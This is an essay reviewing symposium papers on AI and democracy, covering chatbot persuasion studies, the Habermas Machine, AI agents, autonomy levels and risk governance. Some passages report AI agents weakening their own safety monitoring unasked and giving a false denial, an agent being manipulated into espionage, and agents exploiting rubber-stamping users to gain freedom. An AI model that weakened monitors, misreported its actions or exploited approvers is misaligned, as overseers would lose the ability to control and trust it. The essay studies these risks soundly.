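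In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered much less, as Simon and Altay would have predicted. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so truth offers less protection against AI persuasion than it had seemed to.

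In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested how well chatbots could persuade voters about real candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than television-style advertisements usually do. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

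The participants in such experiments have agreed to talk to a machine, usually for money, and the experiments record ratings on a scale rather than votes. A campaign would struggle to get millions of opponents to hold a long conversation with its chatbot. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that, because of the cost of reaching people, traditional campaigning was easier to expand than persuasion by chatbot. Reaching people is much easier for a company whose chatbot they already consult every day. Simon and Altay admit that such a company might manipulate its users for political reasons, but expect that all but the subtlest attempts would be noticed and provoke a backlash. That expectation needs better evidence than the rest of their case, because outsiders can't inspect private conversations as easily as public advertisements.

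### The Habermas Machine

If AI can change minds in conversation, it might also help people who disagree find something they can all accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) examine this use of AI in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, which they presented at the symposium. They work at Google DeepMind, and several of them built the system they discuss, the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based democratic legitimacy on reasoned discussion.

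They begin with what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A democracy should involve as many people as possible, count each person's voice equally, and get people to think carefully about the issues, but it is hard to do all three together. A national vote gives everyone an equal say but requires no discussion. Anyone can argue in an online forum, but organised groups and people with spare time dominate it. Fishkin's Deliberative Polls bring together a sample of citizens for structured discussion on equal terms, but doing this with a whole population would take too much time and money.

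The Habermas Machine works through AI mediation, the use of a language model to draft statements that people with opposing views can accept. A small group gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the process runs as follows:

1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
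3. A second model, the reward model, predicts from each member's paragraph how much that person would agree with each draft. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for every member.
4. The system combines the rankings as if the members had voted, and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
6. Each member writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those as well.

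There are therefore two elections, one that the machine simulates and one that people hold. Both can use the Schulze method, which counts ranked votes by comparing the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins. If the results form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method looks at chains of victories, rates each chain by its weakest victory, and prefers the statement with the stronger chains.

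The choice of counting rule determines what "common ground" means. Suppose that four members of a group want to lower the voting age and one does not, and that they would rate two drafts out of ten like this (the figures are invented):

| Draft | Each of the four supporters | The one opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the age now | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Try it first in local elections | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |

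A rule that maximises average satisfaction picks the first draft, and so does a majority of rankings. A rule that protects the least satisfied person, which philosophers associate with John Rawls, picks the second. In earlier work the DeepMind researchers tried both averaging and the Rawlsian rule. They moved to rankings because comparing scores requires assuming that one person's 9 means the same as another's, and because people can gain influence by exaggerating their scores. Tessler and colleagues regard the explicit rule as an advantage over an ordinary chatbot, since a group can see it and change it, for instance to give a minority more weight. It is harder for the group to see whether the reward model represents each member's views correctly, so Tessler and colleagues want tools that check this continuously.

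Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had tested the system in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), a set of experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain. Groups considered one question at a time for about 15 minutes. When human mediators wrote statements from the same opinions, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine wrote its statement in seconds, compared with several minutes for the mediators. Revised statements won more approval than first ones, and groups ended less divided than they began. The researchers also removed parts of the system in turn and found that the simulated election contributed most to its success.

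The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, its statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight, which some people would see as protecting minorities and others as a bias. The researchers repeated the experiment with a demographically representative British sample and found similar results.

A preference of 56% to 44% is a modest lead, and speed is probably the stronger argument for the machine. It could in principle process the opinions of a whole city, which would ease the part of Fishkin's trilemma that comes from the difficulty of holding large discussions. But the experiments used small groups, and nobody had to live with the result. Members also wrote to the machine instead of talking to one another. Their approval of a statement does not show that it is wise or that it settles anything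 difficult. The machine also cannot identify the kind of disagreement that Overton thought worth preserving.

### Democratic publics

Farrell and Han's more basic objection is that researchers on AI and democracy have adopted a narrow idea of democracy, in which the model institution is the mini-public, a randomly selected, representative group of citizens who deliberate on a question for a limited time. Its members are supposed to set aside their own interests and reason towards the common good. Engineers like the idea because it resembles the problem of combining many scattered opinions into one good answer, which they know how to solve.

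Farrell and Han describe politics as a contest for power between organised groups. Most people enter it because they belong to a group or care about a cause, and they work out what they want with others. Democracy survives only if the losers of an election expect a fair chance of winning later, and parties, movements and associations give them reasons to keep taking part. A mini-public can't do this because it dissolves after its report. Farrell and Han cite President Macron's citizens' assemblies, which they think failed to relieve discontent in France, although one country's experience is weak evidence against the method.

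Farrell and Han want researchers to study democratic publics, lasting groups that form around a shared problem, shape their members' interests and act on those interests. The idea comes from the American philosopher John Dewey and from Jane Addams, who organised immigrants and women in Chicago. A public depends on feedback between what its members believe and what the group as a whole believes about itself. Technologies from the coffee house to the opinion poll have always affected that feedback, and they expect AI to affect it too.

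Their main example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota. It includes 46 Islamic centres and community organisations, churches across the state, about 500 child-care centres, white working-class people in rural areas, groups on ten college campuses and a network of Black barbershops. Its organisers meet for four hours every second Monday to practise their skills and negotiate what the organisation stands for. Leaders from each constituency meet for three hours a month.

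In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights across the United States. ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while the Muslim coalition, the barbershops and some rural members supported the ruling. The organisation was preparing a campaign for new social legislation, and its suburban women wondered why they should belong to a coalition that stopped them from fighting for something so important to them. After difficult discussions, the leaders restated their common goals, agreed where each constituency could pursue its own, and stayed together. In 2023 a wider coalition that included ISAIAH won a large package of social laws, the "Minnesota Miracle", with a one-vote majority in the state senate.

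Farrell and Han credit the years of regular meetings. That is plausible, but their account comes largely from Han's interview with ISAIAH's former director, Doran Schrantz, and they do not compare ISAIAH with a similar coalition that broke up. They also acknowledge that most organisations work less well, and that strong civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis to power, so a group can last without being democratic.

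For such groups, AI could be a poor substitute for organising. Farrell and Han worry that campaigns will use it to send a tailored appeal to each segment of the electorate, which may win votes but builds no loyalty between these voters. They cite a study by Simchon and colleagues on the power of AI targeting, but Simon and Altay consider its results inflated because it asked people how persuasive they found a message and did not measure whether they changed their minds. If Simon and Altay are right, a campaign that replaced organisers with targeted messages might lose that loyalty and gain few votes.

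Both sides discuss the American system for allocating donated kidneys but draw different lessons from it. Doctors, patients and donor families argued for years over a formula that would partly decide who lived, and reached a compromise most of them could accept. Tessler and colleagues say the process took 20 years and call that its only serious limitation. Farrell and Han, who put it at a decade, think the participants developed a sense of common purpose because events kept bringing them together. A fast mediator might have produced the same formula without making people willing to defend it. But patients were waiting for kidneys under the old rules the whole time, and anyone who argues for slow negotiation has to account for the harm to them.

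Farrell and Han call the Habermas Machine "something genuinely new in the world" and think it might help an organisation with conflicting interests find common purposes. They accept that mini-publics can supplement ordinary politics, and admit to having exaggerated the contrast. Tessler and colleagues also have some good answers. They present the machine as one tool for bridging opinions and leave the rest of the deliberation to people or other systems. Its design doesn't require members chosen by lot, so ISAIAH's constituencies could use it as easily as strangers could. Participants also changed their positions during the experiments, so the machine does more than add up existing opinions.

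Members of a real coalition would also have reasons to bargain that the British volunteers lacked. A faction could overstate its objections in the critique round, where the machine already tends to favour minorities. Its leaders might also reject a statement their members liked because accepting it would weaken their position in the next negotiation. Researchers could test the machine under these conditions by giving it to an organisation like ISAIAH for a year and checking whether the resulting agreements hold the next time members have a dispute.

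## Essays on AI agents, risk evaluation and the distribution of power

Two of the symposium's essays are about AI agents, which can take actions on a user's behalf. The Habermas Machine drafts a statement and leaves the rest to people, but an agent could also send the statement to the council, book a hall for the next meeting and remind members who had not replied. Lazar and Cuéllar consider what agents could do to democracies. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, of the University of Washington, consider how much an agent should do without its user's involvement.

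### How agents could weaken democracy

In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar define an agent as a system that can pursue a goal independently and revise its plans along the way. A language model alone does not qualify, because it has no memory of its own and does nothing until someone prompts it. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that feeds it information, carries out its choices and helps it remember and plan.

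The essay is about agents that match competent or expert people at a wide range of computer tasks but still need someone to start or oversee them. These agents have a lot of "task autonomy", because they can finish a piece of work unsupervised, but little "role autonomy", because they don't decide which work needs doing. Lazar and Cuéllar look for features that make a particular harm or benefit more likely, rather than trying to predict whether the benefits of these agents will outweigh the harms.

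They judge agents by two democratic values. The first is a suitable mix of participation and delegation, since citizens should take part in public decisions but also need officials and experts to do some of the work. The second is democratic freedoms, which they, like the symposium's organisers, take to include elected institutions with real power.

Lazar and Cuéllar expect agents to worsen four existing problems. They think the loss of American manufacturing jobs to China increased support for populists, and that job losses caused by agents could do the same. Agents could post false claims online and defend them with arguments and sources, which might drive real people out of public debate. Governments could use agents to search through surveillance data and act against the individuals they find. Technology companies could become richer and more powerful.

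The essay gives figures for the last of these. Americans earn more than $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had a combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. Capturing about a sixth of those wages would double the five companies' revenue. But customers would have to pay them a large part of what the replaced workers had earned, and competition between sellers of agents might push the price far lower.

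Agents could also create new threats, including political manipulation by AI companions. Lazar and Cuéllar agree with Simon and Altay that political advertising changes few minds, but they think a relationship is much more persuasive than an advertisement. Winning someone's trust to manipulate them used to take a person months. An AI companion could do it cheaply with millions of people, and a new owner could buy a harmless companion service and use it for propaganda. Lazar and Cuéllar admit that nobody yet knows whether this would work, and that realistic experiments could be very unethical. Early evidence suggests that people become attached to companions, but it doesn't show that companions could change their politics.

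The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. Lazar and Cuéllar warned that agents would let attackers do far more with the same number of people, and that organisations with poor security would suffer even if defenders gained more overall. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's coding agent into spying on about 30 targets worldwide, and the agent carried out roughly 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.

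### The obedient bureaucracy

Lazar and Cuéllar also fear that agents could remove a check on political leaders. A president's orders now pass through officials and soldiers who can object, delay or resign. If agents ran large parts of the government and simply followed instructions, a leader could use the state "like an exoskeleton". Developers could give agents grounds to refuse some orders, but Lazar and Cuéllar note that this has its own risks. Someone would have to decide which orders, and a leader who controlled that decision could remove the safeguard.

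Agents in late 2026 are less obedient than this fear assumes. In two cases OpenAI reported in October, some of its agents weakened their safety monitoring, which nobody had asked them to do. An autocrat could not count on such agents to carry out orders exactly.

That should give citizens little comfort, because an official who refuses an illegal order protects them from the leader, while an agent that exceeds its instructions may harm them in ways even the leader did not intend. In a government, a false denial like the one from OpenAI's agent could also keep a court or legislature from finding out who was responsible. Two cases don't show how often agents disobey, and an autocrat might be satisfied with agents that obey nearly all the time.

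### Agents on the citizen's side

Lazar and Cuéllar propose three uses of agents that could support democracy. An agent could help people act on their considered goals, for instance by choosing what they see online to serve their interests instead of a platform's. It could shield them from surveillance, cyberattacks and manipulative companions. It could also act as an advocate, advising someone a powerful opponent is trying to silence with lawsuits, or representing a community group with too few staff to attend every hearing.

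Lazar and Cuéllar think citizens could get such agents because many companies can build advanced models and the cost of running them is falling fast. This is in tension with their fear of enormous technology companies, since no firm could easily capture a large share of the nation's wages if many sold cheap agents. If a few firms come to dominate, citizens will depend on the same firms they need protection from. Lazar and Cuéllar recognise this danger and expect competition to fade unless governments support it. A protective agent would also have to see most of what its owner does, which would make it very valuable to anyone who took control of it.

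Lazar and Cuéllar do not want agents to take over democracy's central tasks. People excluded from politics remain excluded if agents speak for them. Voters who lose need to understand how a decision was made before they can reasonably accept it, and few could check how a large AI model works. Farrell and Han's argument about organised power suggests a further limit, since an agent that represents a group at hearings does nothing to hold its members together.

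Lazar and Cuéllar mainly recommend strengthening courts, parliaments, parties, public-service media and civic associations, which they consider more urgent than any technical remedy. They want researchers to track which agents companies are building and how people use them. They argue that lawmakers should not assume that a person may hand an agent any task they could lawfully hand to another person. In their view, democracies should immediately limit their own use of agents for surveillance, and should require providers of AI companions to prove that their products neither manipulate users nor harm them psychologically. They also want governments and private funders to pay for agents that help citizens.

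### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. By this definition, a simple program that does calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, has more autonomy than a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every step.

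They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. The background calculator has little agency because it cannot browse the web or send a message. Developers can therefore restrain an agent by taking away some of its tools or by making it involve its user more often. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of human control relies on both methods.

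The scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a research report on the economic effects of generative AI. The same differences appear if a parent asks an agent to arrange a family holiday:

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the parent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises hotel reviews on request | Plans the holiday and makes every decision |
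| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and compares trains while the parent looks at hotels | Edits the plan, shares the work and can take over any task |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the planning and asks whether the family prefers the coast or the mountains | Gives preferences and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | Chooses the destination, trains and hotel | Supplies a password and approves the payment |
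| 5. Observer | Plans and books everything | Reads a log of the agent's actions and can switch it off |

The change from level 3 to level 4 is easy to miss because the agent asks questions at both. A level 3 agent asks what kind of holiday the family wants, while a level 4 agent picks a holiday and asks the parent to confirm it.

Feng and colleagues do not treat higher levels as better. Level 1 suits expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and it also suits people who want to learn a skill. Level 4 suits jobs with many small decisions that do little harm if they go wrong. They think the risks of level 5 will outweigh its benefits in most cases, though it may be justified inside a closed simulation or where human intervention would make the result worse.

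### Certificates and approvals

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The issuer would run its own private tests before granting the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or environment.

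Certificates could also help developers combine agents. A group of only level 1 agents would get nothing done, because each would wait for instructions. A group of level 5 agents might hardly communicate, which would make it hard to steer or audit.

To find an agent's level, testers would choose a pass mark and let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it passed, it would be at level 5. If it failed, they would repeat the tasks with the kind of help an approver gives, then the kind a consultant gives, and so on until it passed. The level would therefore depend partly on capability, which the measure is supposed to exclude. An incompetent agent that never asks for help would fail the first round and be placed below level 5, even if its owner left it running unsupervised. People may need a warning about that agent more than about a competent one.

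In July 2026, Liu and colleagues adopted the scale for a risk-management tool that helps organisations classify the agents they build for themselves. Users select a level, and the tool treats levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. It also scores an agent on up to twelve other features, such as whether its actions are reversible and how sensitive its data are. A top score on any of these puts the agent in the high-risk group, whatever its level. This is a sensible correction, because a level 4 agent that can delete a hospital's records is dangerous even if it asks before acting.

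But the organisation chooses the level itself, with no outside test, so this is not the certification that Feng and colleagues proposed. The tool also gives its lowest autonomy score to agents that need a person to approve every action, although approval can become meaningless. A parent who has confirmed 30 small bookings may confirm the next one without noticing that the hotel is non-refundable. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem, and warn that an agent with aims of its own could exploit an inattentive user to gain more freedom. Counting approvals would not reveal the problem, but a tester could slip in requests that the user ought to refuse and record how many get through.

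The other roles have weaknesses too. Level 2 requires users to know when to take over from an agent, but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood this. An observer at level 5 depends on the kind of monitoring that OpenAI's agents weakened. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a level 4 system may have no human approver. A scale built around the user also offers little protection to anyone else. In the espionage case that Anthropic disclosed, the users were the spies, so involving them more closely would not have protected their targets.

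### Testing for harms that build up

If lawmakers required providers of AI companions to prove their products are safe, the providers would need suitable tests. Most existing safety tests give a model one prompt and judge the reply. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues explain in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2024, since revised) why such tests miss harms that develop over repeated use.

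Replies that are harmless on their own can do harm when repeated. If a companion chatbot tells a lonely user "I'm always here for you" once, the message is kind, but if it does so every night for months, the user may stop calling friends. Other behaviour appears only after several exchanges, so single-exchange tests miss it. These tests also tend to assume a typical user, although models respond differently to different people. Above all, they cover only the model's words. A tester can identify a manipulative sentence by reading it, but has to study the user to find out whether it worked.

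Ibrahim and colleagues propose tests that begin with a realistic purpose for using a model, such as seeking emotional support or writing a report. Researchers would then measure changes in users' beliefs, feelings and behaviour. They might ask users how much they regret a decision, count how often users consult the model, or check whether users follow its advice and disclose private information. They could also judge the quality of what the user and the model produce together.

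This evidence could come from several sources. Records of real conversations show how people behave, but companies own most of them and sharing them threatens privacy. Controlled experiments can establish causes but are expensive and artificial. Simulated users let researchers study dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but they can misrepresent real people, especially those from marginalised groups. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using experiments with people to find which patterns in a model's behaviour cause harm, then checking for those patterns with cheaper automatic tests.

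Researchers have begun to do this. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Phang and others that combined an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of users' emotional well-being. They describe the body of such research as small but growing, and many of the platforms that could make it routine support only single sessions. Even good tests of this kind would mainly detect harm to individuals, such as users becoming more dependent on a chatbot, and could not show what happens to a democracy when most of its citizens use the same one.

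### An index of power

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), propose an index to track how much power universities, governments, technology companies and civil society have over one another as AI develops. They follow the political scientist Robert Dahl in treating power as a relationship in which one party gets another to do something it would not otherwise do. A company may have great power over a university and little over a court, so a single figure for its total power would mean little.

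The index would describe each relationship in six dimensions. Here is how they might apply to a technology company's power over a university, with invented figures:

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Bases: the company's resources | Money and computing power |
| Means: how it uses them | Research grants |
| Scope: what it can influence | The university's choice of research topics |
| Degree: how much it changes the likelihood of an action | The chance of studying a topic rises from 20% to 50% |
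| Cost to the company | The price of the grants |
| Cost to the university | Less freedom if it accepts, less money if it refuses |

The degree of power in this example is 30 percentage points. Four groups have 12 one-way relationships, so even with only one number for each dimension, each update of the index would require 72 numbers. The real total would be higher, because a start-up and Google cannot be treated as one group. Kim and colleagues suggest combining the results into a profile for each group, but accept that the dimensions may not be comparable; there is no known way to measure research grants and the power to pass a law on the same scale.

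Most of the data needed are also missing. To calculate the degree of influence, researchers would have to estimate what the university would have done without the grant. Other indicators would be rough substitutes, such as the number of press releases an organisation issues as a measure of its influence over the political agenda. Kim and colleagues leave the choice of indicators and data to a panel of experts, who would answer several rounds of questions anonymously so that powerful members could not dominate.

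Their paper covers only the first of the ten steps that a standard handbook recommends for building an index, and contains no scores. The four groups also need more thought. Civil society includes both well-organised associations and people who belong to none, a difference that Farrell and Han consider crucial to political power. Lazar and Cuéllar observe that some technology leaders were using the power of the American state in 2025, which makes it harder to separate companies from government.

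*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents a narrower index that would be easier to compile. It rates AI producers on how much the people affected by their systems can shape the systems' objectives, data, safeguards and use. This requires evidence about each producer, but not an estimate of its influence over every other group. However, a company could score well for consulting the public while its power over governments kept growing.

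### Choosing where to reduce a risk

Mulligan, Marda and Wang focus more on who should act on a risk, and where. In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* (2026), they argue that regulators and companies concentrate too much on AI models. They distinguish a hazard, which makes future harm more likely, from the harm itself. Harm usually results from several causes acting together, so companies can remove many hazards from their models without making people much safer. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the United States spent $14.5 billion on flood defences for New Orleans, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

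Mulligan and colleagues begin with a harm and map the people, organisations and technology that contribute to it. They then look for the points where action would do the most good and ask who is best suited to act at each one. A suitable organisation needs expertise and the practical capacity to act. It may also need independence from the industry and a claim to represent the people affected. Few AI companies have all four qualities, so their approach usually requires several organisations to work together.

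Their example is image-based sexual abuse, which includes sharing someone's intimate pictures without consent and using AI to create fake ones. Real pictures of victims can end up in the data that developers use to train image models. AI companies could remove them, but the firms that compile the data are better placed to do so, because removing the pictures from a dataset once keeps them out of the training of every model that uses it. These firms could find the pictures with the help of StopNCII and Take It Down, services that work directly with victims.

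Model developers are well placed to stop their systems from generating new abusive images, though they need victims' groups to help define what counts as abuse and outside auditors to check the results. These measures don't stop people from sharing images that already exist. To address that, Mulligan and colleagues turn to websites, search engines, payment companies and the law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, targets people who knowingly publish such images and requires platforms to remove them when a victim reports them.

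Many of these measures are already in use, though not necessarily because anyone used the model to choose them. Mulligan and colleagues applied their model to existing laws and to voluntary commitments that several AI and payment companies made to the Biden administration in 2024. Their example shows that the model can organise a complicated response and identify who is missing from it. They give no figures on whether the abuse has become less common, which is how they think risk management should be judged.
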